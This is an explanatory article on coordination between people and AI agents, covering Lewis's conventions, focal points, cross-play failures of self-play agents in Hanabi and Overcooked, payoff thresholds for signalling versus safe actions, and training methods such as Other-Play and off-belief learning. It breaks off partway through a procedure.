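# Coordination and conventions between people and AI agents

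## Coordination problems, conventions and unfamiliar partners

Human–AI coordination is the problem of getting people and AI agents to act together when the best action for each depends on what the other does. The same problem arises between people. Suppose a phone call between two people, A and B, drops and both want to resume it. If both redial, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. One has to redial while the other waits, and whoever redials pays for the call. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), with A's payoff listed first in each cell.

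| | B calls back | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a *coordination problem*, a situation with several good joint solutions in which each party's best action depends on what the other does. The two good solutions here are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own action. When A calls back and B waits, switching to waiting would lower A's payoff from 1 to 0, and switching to calling would lower B's from 2 to 0.

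Goodwill does not help A and B choose between the two solutions. Studying the table does not help either, because it is symmetric, so any argument that A should call applies equally to B. They could randomise. If each calls back with probability 1/3, calling and waiting both earn 2/3 on average, so neither person has a reason to change and this is a third equilibrium. But it reconnects them only four times in nine, and each earns less on average than even the person who pays for the call earns when they coordinate.

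### What makes a convention

In Oberlin, Ohio, the home town of the philosopher David Lewis, people expected the original caller to call back when a phone call was cut off. Lewis used game theory to analyse practices like this one in his book *Convention* (1969). Most later philosophical work on convention starts from his definition, even when it argues against it.

Take a group of people who keep meeting the same kind of situation, and call some regularity in their behaviour R. For Lewis, R is a convention if five things hold whenever the situation comes up:

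1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants everyone to follow R, provided that all of them, or all but one, do so.
5. There is some alternative, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and which each person would want everyone to follow if all of them, or all but one, followed that instead.

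The five conditions must also be *common knowledge*: everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

In the telephone case, R is "the original caller calls back" and R′ is "the person who received the call calls back". The third condition fits only loosely, since each person would rather the other paid. The fourth is stronger than the condition for a Nash equilibrium, because it requires not only that nobody wants to change their own action but also that nobody wants anyone else to change theirs. The fifth captures the sense in which conventions are arbitrary, since the opposite practice would have worked just as well in Oberlin.

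Many regularities fail this test. Everyone eats and sleeps, but not because others do. Someone who always paces while on the telephone has a habit, and no one else's best action depends on it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates conventions, which are self-enforcing, from norms, which people back with informal sanctions, and from formal rules, which are imposed by an authority. A practice can be more than one of these. Drivers had converged on a side of the road before legislators wrote it into law, and a driver who keeps to the right would still do so without the threat of a fine, because of the oncoming traffic. Prisoners of war have converged on cigarettes as money without an authority telling them to.

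Two of the many objections to Lewis's definition bear on machines. Some philosophers reject the common-knowledge requirement, and Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. A looser definition avoids both objections by treating a convention as a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, that people follow because they expect others to, and that could have been otherwise. AI researchers often loosen the definition further. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses "convention" for the interlocking parts of an agent's way of playing, whether or not the agent explicitly represents them, so an agent can have conventions in this sense that no person has ever followed.

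People can often coordinate even where no convention exists yet. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. He also asked people to divide $100 with a partner by making separate claims, with both getting nothing if the claims added up to more than $100. Of the 40 people asked, 36 claimed $50. Schelling called such answers *focal points*, which are solutions that people choose without communicating because they stand out to all of them. Grand Central is a focal point because both people know the city's habits and can count on each other to know them, even though a library would be just as good a place to meet. An agent without that background has no reason to choose the station over other places.

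### Why an agent can score well and still fail with a stranger

In most of this research, an AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed so far. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. For example, the best response to someone who waits by the telephone is to call.

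*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. In training, the program controls both players and adjusts their policies to raise the score. This method produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. The two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and in such games an unfamiliar opponent does little harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two small decision trees, one competitive and one cooperative. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human replies badly. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points for both players if the human makes the best move. The human makes the other move, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

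Coordination can fail even if nobody errs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers. They get 1 point each if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. An agent in self-play settles on some lever, and which one it settles on depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers it started from. Suppose three developers each train an agent this way, and the agents settle on levers 2, 7 and 7. Testing separately trained agents together is called *cross-play*, and it gives this table of scores:

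| | Agent A (lever 2) | Agent B (lever 7) | Agent C (lever 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent B** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent C** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 1, and the cross-play scores in the other six cells average 0.33. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, read a large gap between the two averages as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training. With many more agents spread evenly over the ten levers, the cross-play average would fall towards 0.1, the average score for random guessing. Yet every agent in the table scored perfectly in training, and its policy is a best response to the only partner it trained with.

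Self-play does not always produce agents that coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team (2025)* reports that agents trained with IPPO, a common self-play method, did about as well with unfamiliar teammates as agents trained with a changing set of partners. Still, Wolski and colleagues (2026) describe arbitrary conventions as the typical result of standard training methods.

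In cross-play studies, "separately trained" agents usually come from one team running the same code several times with different random seeds. This method might understate the differences between agents from independent developers. Wolski and colleagues checked this for one algorithm designed for unfamiliar partners. They wrote 22 variants of the code, threw out 11 whose agents played poorly even in self-play, and paired agents from the rest in a game called Yokai. Scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same variant and 4.85 between agents from different variants, so changing the code made little difference in this game. But the variants differed only in coding details, and independent developers might make choices that differ much more.

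### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting, with no prior agreement on how to play this particular task. Hu and colleagues ask what training method several firms should all adopt if they build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody foresaw. The designers are allowed to agree on the method in advance, but not on which lever to choose. Hu and colleagues also rule out shared labels. The lever numbers in the table above are only for the reader. The agents have no common numbering and no distinctive label, such as a single red lever among blue ones, to serve as a focal point.

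*Ad hoc teamwork* means joining unfamiliar partners and adapting to how they already behave. The idea dates from Bowling and McCracken (2005), and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends it to language models that must work together in ordinary prose. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define the problem by three assumptions. The newcomer could not coordinate with its teammates beforehand. It cannot change their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. Everyone shares a common objective, even if some also have private aims that do not conflict with it. Their example is a drop-in soccer match among strangers, where a player can notice that a teammate is fast and treat them as a striker but cannot assign positions before kick-off.

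Researchers disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) uses the terms almost interchangeably. Hu and colleagues distinguish them more sharply. In their definition of zero-shot coordination, the agent has no time to learn about its partner, and it needs to succeed only with partners whose designers also prepared them to work with strangers.

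That last restriction matters when the partner is a person, because people haven't been trained for the zero-shot setting and have conventions of their own. Hu and colleagues defend cross-play between machines as an easy proxy for play with people, arguing that agents which fail with other runs of their own training method are unlikely to succeed with people. This is a reasonable argument for treating a low cross-play score as a bad sign, but a high score may mean only that the machines have converged on the same strange conventions.

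### Why AI researchers took up the problem

Dafoe and colleagues argued that research on cooperation should be its own field. The most famous successes of multi-agent AI had come in games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, Go and StarCraft, but pure conflict is rare outside games. They found that roughly 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. They also argued for starting early, because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, precedents and protocols, and widespread deployment of AI systems could lock in poor ones.

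They cited two games of pure common interest, Hanabi and Overcooked, as evidence that the field was already changing direction. Most later experiments on unfamiliar partners use one or the other.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who win or lose as a team. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player does one of the following:

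- **Hint.** The player points out all the cards of one colour, or of one rank, in a teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player tries to add a card to a stack. If it does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. A team that loses all three lives scores 0.

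Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards it needs, so hints must convey more than their literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card, the player holding it can infer that it is playable, because there would be little other reason to mention it. People reason this way even in their first game.

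Agents trained in self-play develop their own codes. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner, from another training run, took the hint to mean "play your second card". They trained 12 agents with the same method, varying the random seed and neural network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with each other.

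The size of the drop depends on the learning algorithm. Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of one algorithm produced incompatible codes, while separate runs of another, Rainbow, produced nearly the same code, in which a hint about rank usually meant that the newest card was playable. They suspect that Rainbow had few codes to choose from because its memory was very short.

Comparing Hanabi scores across studies takes some care because the scoring rules differ. When a team runs out of lives, Bard and colleagues give it 0, as the published rules do, but Hu and colleagues let it keep its points in games with people. The choice hardly affects self-play scores, but it greatly affects scores between strangers, who lose lives by misreading each other. It also changes how much a player risks by acting on an ambiguous hint.

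### Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built the simplified two-player version that researchers use. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook moves one square, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. They try to serve as much soup as possible before time runs out.

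Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. When both try to enter the same square, neither moves, at least in the version used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024). Two cooks who keep making the same choice can block each other indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues saw this in programs they had trained to imitate human players, which sometimes walked into each other repeatedly until the researchers added a rule that made them move at random.

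The five kitchens test different skills. Cramped Room is so small that collisions are the main problem. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must avoid blocking each other as they move between two corners. Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to a different job. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quickest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it, but this is easy to miss.

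Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in the Asymmetric Advantages layout when a person and an agent fail to divide tasks efficiently. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. Given the layout, the fastest plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person heads for a dish instead. An agent whose policy assumes an optimal partner predicts that the person will turn back for the onion, so it keeps heading for a dish too. Both fetch dishes for the same soup, and the second pot stays unfilled.

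## Theory: when to rely on a convention and when to act safely

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner can often either act on a convention that the partner may not share or take a *safe action*, one whose result depends little on how the partner interprets or responds to it. Examples include spelling out a plan in full and doing a job alone. Safe actions usually take extra time or effort, or give up part of the benefit of successful coordination. Simple games show how likely and how harmful a misunderstanding has to be before the safe action is the better choice.

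### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game that isolates the choice between relying on a convention and acting safely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, whose view is blocked by a wall, tries to guess which it is. They share a single score. Alice moves first and has four options. She can turn on a light on Bob's side of the wall or leave it off, neither of which changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or bail out, which ends the game with 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out, which scores half a point.

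The light could give Bob all the information he needs, but "on" could mean either cat or dog, and the two codes have the same payoffs. Alice and Bob score 10 if they have the same code in mind and −10 if they have opposite codes in mind. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 whichever code Bob has in mind, so it is the safe action.

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. Signalling then earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only when q is above 0.75. If Alice has no idea which code Bob will use, q is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average, less than bailing out. In self-play training, an agent's partner always shares its code, so q is 1 and spending points on the wall looks like a waste. Language models receive no such training in the game, yet *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that many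 of them signal.

Once the light is on, Bob's alternative to guessing earns only 0.5 points, so he should guess if he is more than 52.5% sure of the code. If he is 60% sure, guessing earns 2 points on average, so he should guess even though Alice would have done better to remove the wall. A partner's willingness to act on a signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal was worth sending.

### How the threshold depends on the stakes

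Now replace the loss of 10 with a loss of L. Signalling beats removing the wall when

10q − L(1 − q) > 5, which rearranges to q > (5 + L)/(10 + L).

| Loss from a wrong guess (L) | Signal only if q is above | Equivalent odds | Unbroken run of successes needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 1.2 to 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 3 to 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 21 to 1 | 65 |

The last column applies if Alice has to estimate q from experience. It gives the shortest run of successes that would happen less than 5% of the time if q were only at the threshold. Going from L = 10 to L = 100 raises the threshold by just over a quarter but makes the run she needs about six times as long. Nine in ten people chose the even split in Schelling's $100 experiment, which makes it a strong focal point, but a signal that partners read correctly that often is reliable enough when L is 10 and not when L is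 100.

The absolute size of the payoffs makes no difference to a *risk-neutral* agent, meaning one that cares only about the average result. If every payoff is a thousand times larger, both sides of the inequality are too, and the factor cancels. The payoffs matter only through the ratio of two distances: how far failure falls below the safe result and how far success rises above it. In Cat and Dog these distances are L + 5 and 5, and their ratio gives the odds in the table. The *stakes* of a coordination problem, as used here, are this ratio. Two traders moving millions may therefore face lower stakes than two nurses handing over a patient.

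The price of the safe action matters as well. If removing the wall costs c instead of 5, it is worth doing whenever

c < (1 − q)(10 + L).

The right-hand side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the difference in payoff between success and failure. When q = 0.95, it is 5.5 if L is 100 and 1 if L is 10, so giving up 5 is worthwhile only in the first case.

*Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a passenger who can pay to correct a self-driving taxi. The taxi does not know how much the passenger dislikes uncertainty. One route has an average cost of 30 and a variance of 400, and another has an average of 35 and a variance of 100. If the passenger adds 0.01 times the variance to the average cost, the first route is better, at 34 against 36. With a weight of 0.05, the second is better, at 40 against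 50. Paying for a signal is worthwhile only if it could change what the taxi does, so the passenger sends none while the routes are the same. At the fork the passenger sends one, and because it reveals the passenger's preference, no more are needed.

These calculations assume that Alice and Bob share the loss from removing the wall. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies cases in which one agent gives up reward to uncover a fact that mainly helps another, so revealing it can be good for the team but bad for the agent who does it. Suppose Alice loses the full 5 points for removing the wall and gets half of every other gain or loss. Removing the wall then earns her nothing overall, so she would rather bail out for half a point, or signal once q passes 0.55. She never removes the wall, even when q is between 0.55 and 0.75 and removing it is best for the pair.

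### Repeated games

If Alice and Bob play many rounds, an attempt at signalling also teaches them something. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and the first result settles the convention, so that they make no mistakes afterwards. Over n rounds, signalling from the start earns (10 − L)/2 + 10(n − 1) on average, and removing the wall every time earns 5n. Signalling comes out ahead when

n > 1 + L/10.

That means more than 2 rounds when L is 10, and more than 11 when L is 100.

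The first attempt earns L/2 less than removing the wall would have, and each later round earns back 5. An agent therefore gives up half a point to learn the code when L is 1 and 50 points when L is 100. If a code learned in the low-stakes game carries over to the high-stakes one, it makes sense to learn it in the low-stakes game. More generally, conventions are best formed in low-stakes interactions that recur often. In rare, high-stakes interactions, an agent that does not already share a convention with its partner does better to reveal or confirm.

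The assumption that one result settles everything is optimistic. After a failure, either Alice must change her code or Bob must change his reading. If both change, they fail again, just as two people calling each other get another busy signal if both redial at once. A new partner may also arrive before later rounds have made up for the first loss.

When L is 100, even an established convention that fails once in 20 rounds averages only 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points per round, which is still less than removing the wall every time. Playing more rounds does not help, because the convention earns less on average in every round.

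### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists usually study this trade-off with the *stag hunt*, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, a stag is worth 10 units, split equally, and a hare is worth 3. The table shows one hunter's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

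| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Both hunters hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* because both hunters earn more there than in the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game like this one means that hunting hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to do either. Hunting hare then earns 3, while hunting stag earns 2.5 on average. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 60% likely to hunt stag too.

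*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes the same idea using the "basin of attraction" of stag, the range of beliefs about the partner for which stag is the better choice. Here the basin covers 40% of possible beliefs. Stag would be risk-dominant if it covered more than half.

A worse payoff for failed coordination can raise the confidence a player needs to attempt it without changing which outcome is payoff-dominant. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), hunting together pays each player 2, foraging pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2, −6 or −10 in three versions of the game. Hunting together is payoff-dominant in all three, but the confidence a player needs that the other will hunt rises from 0.75 to 0.875 to 0.917. The −2 version has the same threshold as the original Cat and Dog game, where removing the wall is the safe choice, as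 foraging is here.

The two games differ in what the players are unsure about. Each hunter knows what hunting stag involves and doubts only whether the other will take the risk. Alice may be certain that Bob will act on her signal but not know how he will interpret it. Reassurance that the partner is willing would therefore help the hunters but not Alice.

### How risk aversion changes which equilibrium wins

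We can't tell from either kind of dominance what players will do. One way to predict it is to imagine a large population whose members meet at random, usually choose the best response to what the others are doing, and occasionally make mistakes. As *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains, when mistakes become very rare, a population playing a two-action coordination game spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is because it takes fewer mistakes to tip the population into that equilibrium than out of it. In the stag hunt above, 60% of a hare-hunting population would have to switch by mistake before stag became the better choice, while only 40% of a stag-hunting population would have to switch before hare did.

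That result assumes risk-neutral agents. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, worked out what happens when agents care about risk. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E means the average. For small β this is close to the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. A negative β gives extra weight to bad outcomes and describes a risk-averse agent, a positive β describes a risk-seeking one, and β = 0 gives back the plain average.

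They proved that when the equilibrium with the higher payoff differs from the one with the better worst case, there is a single critical value of β. Below it, a large enough population settles on the safer equilibrium, and above it, on the one with the higher payoff. In the stag hunt above, if mistakes are equally likely however much they reduce an agent's payoff, the critical value is about 0.16, so risk-neutral agents hunt hare and only fairly risk-seeking ones hunt stag. If a hare is worth 2 instead of 3, the critical value drops to about −0.16, so risk-neutral agents hunt stag, but sufficiently risk-averse ones still hunt hare. When one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, the population settles there whatever its attitude to risk.

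*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows a similar pattern in agents that learn a repeated stag hunt. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team scores near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on stag, with scores near 60. When their partners behaved more noisily, the hare hunters kept most of their score, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But stag hunters could lose two-thirds of their score and still do as well as hare hunters that lost nothing, so this robustness may not be worth having.

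Risk aversion also makes the threshold for signalling depend on the scale of the payoffs. With β = −0.1, Alice needs q to be above about 0.90 before she signals in the original Cat and Dog game. If every payoff doubles, she needs about 0.97. A risk-neutral agent has a threshold of 0.75 in both cases. An agent built to maximise an average score may therefore take chances that a more cautious human partner would refuse, even if they agree on every payoff and probability.

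Average scores can hide this difference. Hayler and colleagues point out that a pair scoring 10 in 80% of games and 0 in the rest has the same average as a pair that always scores 8. They therefore report the rate of coordination failures separately.

The theorem has limited bearing on a first meeting between a person and an agent because it describes large populations over long periods, as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In its main form, everyone also has the same attitude to risk. Mohammadi and colleagues consider two populations with different attitudes, which is closer to a world of people and machines, but their results for that case are less complete.

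### The coordinated attack problem

So far q has been a given number. In practice, each party's confidence depends on the other's, which can make coordination difficult even when both know exactly what they should do.

In the *coordinated attack problem*, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy and will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, but cannot be sure that it arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but cannot be sure that it arrived either. The same is true of every further message, so no number of messages can give the generals common knowledge of the plan.

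Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, use a version with payoffs. If conditions are good, a joint attack pays each player a. Attacking alone pays b, and holding back pays c whatever the other does. If conditions are bad, even a joint attack pays less than c. A player should attack only if the probability that conditions are good and the other will attack is above

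(c − b)/(a − b).

With the stag hunt's numbers this is 3/5, the same 0.6 as before.

The players need enough *common p-belief*, not certainty. This means that both believe conditions are good with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that the other believes it, and so on without end. Nobody could check an infinite list of beliefs, but the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a single event can establish all of these beliefs. Whenever the event happens, both players must be at least p sure that it has happened and at least p sure that conditions are good. A loudspeaker announcement that both can hear is an example.

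To see how much shared belief people need, Krafft and colleagues turned to an experiment by Kyle Thomas and colleagues. Participants played a baker who could make dinner rolls alone for a sure profit of 1, or try to make hot dogs with the butcher. On a good day hot dogs paid each of them 1.1, but a baker who tried alone got nothing. The threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. All the participants knew that it was a good day, and the experiment varied what else they knew:

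- **Private knowledge.** The baker has no information about what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge.** The baker knows that the butcher knows the price, but the butcher is unaware that the baker knows it.
- **Tertiary knowledge.** The butcher also knows that the baker knows the price, but is unaware that the baker has been told this.
- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announces the price to both.

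People rarely tried to make hot dogs when they had only private knowledge and usually did when they had common knowledge. Rates in the two middle conditions fell in between and were similar, even though one condition involves an extra layer of knowledge. In the best-fitting of four models, people try to coordinate with a probability equal to the level of common p-belief they perceive. They become more likely to take the risk as shared belief grows, rather than requiring a fixed amount of it. This fits the similar rates in the middle conditions, because common p-belief is only as strong as its weakest layer and both conditions contain the same amount of doubt, at different depths. A model in which people always try to coordinate above the 0.91 threshold and never below it gave predictions that were too extreme.

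The evidence for this model is limited. Krafft and colleagues had few data points, had no separate data to test the model on, and chose one of its settings because it improved the fit. A model with only three steps of reasoning did nearly as well. But the main pattern has some later support. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people keep track of a few layers of who knows what and assume the rest when an event is witnessed publicly. Participants in its two studies made this inference, though they sometimes extended it too far or confused one state of knowledge with another. This suggests that an agent working with people may gain little from another private acknowledgement and a lot from a message that everyone can see everyone else receiving.

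Krafft and colleagues also tested whether an agent could use their model. They simulated agents playing with the people in the experiment and varied the threshold. An agent that tried to coordinate whenever it knew conditions were good did well when the risk was low. One that waited until it knew that both players knew this did well when the risk was high. An agent that used the model to predict the person's choice, and chose its best response, did well in both cases. It did worse than an agent that always held back, but only when the risk was very high. The simulation reused choices people had already made, so its results depend on people behaving the same way at every level of risk. The original participants did largely ignore changes in payoffs, but those changes covered a much narrower range.

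### The cost of always acting safely

One objection is that an agent that always acts safely gives up the gains from coordination and never builds the convention needed to get them. In ten rounds of Cat and Dog, removing the wall every time earns 50 points. Signalling from the start earns 100 if the codes match and 80 if they do not, as long as the first result settles the convention.

Hayler and colleagues saw this happen in a ten-round version of the game. Language models paired with copies of themselves averaged between 77 and 96 points, depending on the model and the version, but only about 50 when told to avoid arbitrary conventions. Off-belief learning, a training method that interprets a partner's past actions as if they had been random, would have the same weakness, because it discards any convention that forms during play. Hayler and colleagues call this problem under-coordination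 and consider it better than the opposite problem, relying on conventions that nobody shares.

Which policy is better depends on the stakes. When L is 100, signalling from the start earns either 100 or −10 over the ten rounds, an average of 45, and always removing the wall is better. When L is 10, always removing the wall is clearly worse. The objection is therefore a good argument against a fixed rule of caution, but not against the threshold, because an agent that works out the threshold will experiment when mistakes do little harm and many rounds remain.

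A choice that feels careful is not always a safe action in the sense used here. After a dropped phone call, for example, the result of waiting for the other person to redial depends entirely on what that person does.

Partners can sometimes build a convention without gambling on it. In Cat and Dog, Alice must choose between the light and the wall. If she could remove the wall and turn on the light in the same round, Bob would see the animal and the signal together and could learn the code from them. The pair would earn 5 points in that round and up to 10 in each later round. From the second round on, they would be ahead of a pair that always removed the wall, however large L was. An agent has this option if it can explain a signal in words the first time it uses it. It still has to check that its partner has understood, because at L = 100 a code that fails once in 20 rounds is worse than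 no code.

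## Training experiments: avoiding arbitrary conventions

Several training methods try to stop agents from forming codes that a stranger could not guess.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020. The method uses a game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi is one example, and there are 120 ways to rearrange the game's five colours.

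Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If π₂ hints red to mean "play your newest card", φ(π₂) may hint green to mean the same thing. In practice, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails most of the time, so the agents learn not to use it.

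Hu and colleagues show the effect with a new version of the lever game, in which nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The table gives average scores with an independent partner.

| | Partner from self-play | Partner from Other-Play | Partner choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play (one of the nine 1-point levers)** | 0.11 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Other-Play (the 0.9-point lever)** | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
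| **Random choice among all ten** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In a game where two players score only if they pull the same lever, nine levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. Self-play never settles on the tenth lever, because each of the others scores more in training. But two agents trained separately by self-play pull the same lever only one time in nine. Other-Play accounts for this by randomly relabelling the nine equivalent levers during training. Always pulling one of them then scores only 1/9 on average, because the partner may pull any of the nine. Relabelling doesn't affect the tenth lever, because no other lever has the same payoff, so pulling it still scores 0.9. Other-Play would choose it even if it paid 0.12, since that is more than 1/9.

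Pulling the distinctive lever can be the better choice even when the partner probably won't pull it. If the partner pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, pulling it is better when 0.9p > (1 − p)/9, or p above about 0.11. A self-play partner, however, never pulls it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to choose at random among the nine.

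In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score of one self-play method from 2.52 to 15.32. It raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07 for a stronger version whose agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. Self-play scores stayed near 24 throughout. Some private codes survived. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". A new partner would not guess this code, but shuffling the colours does not disrupt it because it treats them all alike.

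Other-Play agents also tend to settle on rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. When Hu and colleagues tested them again in 2021, the agents averaged 22.81 with a partner that used rank hints this way, but 4.05 with a similar agent that the researchers had nudged towards colour hints. Their high cross-play scores therefore come partly from a habit that the training method happens to produce.

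### Ties that symmetry does not settle

Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method for designers to agree on, but their proof assumes that each game has a single best solution under the Other-Play objective. Treutlein and colleagues found a game with two such solutions. In each of two rounds, the players choose between two identical levers, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After the first round, each player sees what the other chose.

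The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they do not match, they guess again. Two agents that follow the same rule average 0.5 points over the game. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they average −0.5. If training produces each rule half the time, separately trained agents average 0, which is no better than guessing throughout.

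Treutlein and colleagues' solution is to train several agents, compute a number from how each one plays, and keep the agent with the highest number. Every designer uses the same formula, a neural network with fixed random settings, so they all arrive at the same rule. Choosing among up to 32 agents this way brought cross-play close to the best possible score.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal when designers can share anything except labels, then argued that the result showed a flaw in how the problem is defined. A formula that picks winners arbitrarily is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers agreed on in advance. A preference for simpler policies would be easier to justify, and it would favour repeating a lever that had worked. A language model in Hayler and colleagues' lever experiments also planned to do this. Treutlein and colleagues propose letting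 designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, but they acknowledge that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

Other-Play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, had agents search for relabellings that turn one high-scoring policy into another. This requirement is looser than leaving every rule unchanged, so it covers more of the codes a partner might use. In Hanabi, their agents averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for self-play. Other-Play scored lower here than in Hu and colleagues' tests because its results depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. The result was weaker in OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden information, where cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8 but self-play fell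 from 162 to 28. The method doesn't settle the two-lever tie either.

### Off-belief learning

In self-play, one player's habit of sending a code and the other's habit of reading it reinforce each other. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, breaks this loop. The agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed *base policy*, π₀, but assumes that from now on everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning.

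In Hanabi, the procedure works like this:

1. Choose π₀. For the first level, this is a policy that makes random moves.
2. Train a belief model on games played by π₀. The model takes everything a player has seen and predicts the cards in that player's own hand.
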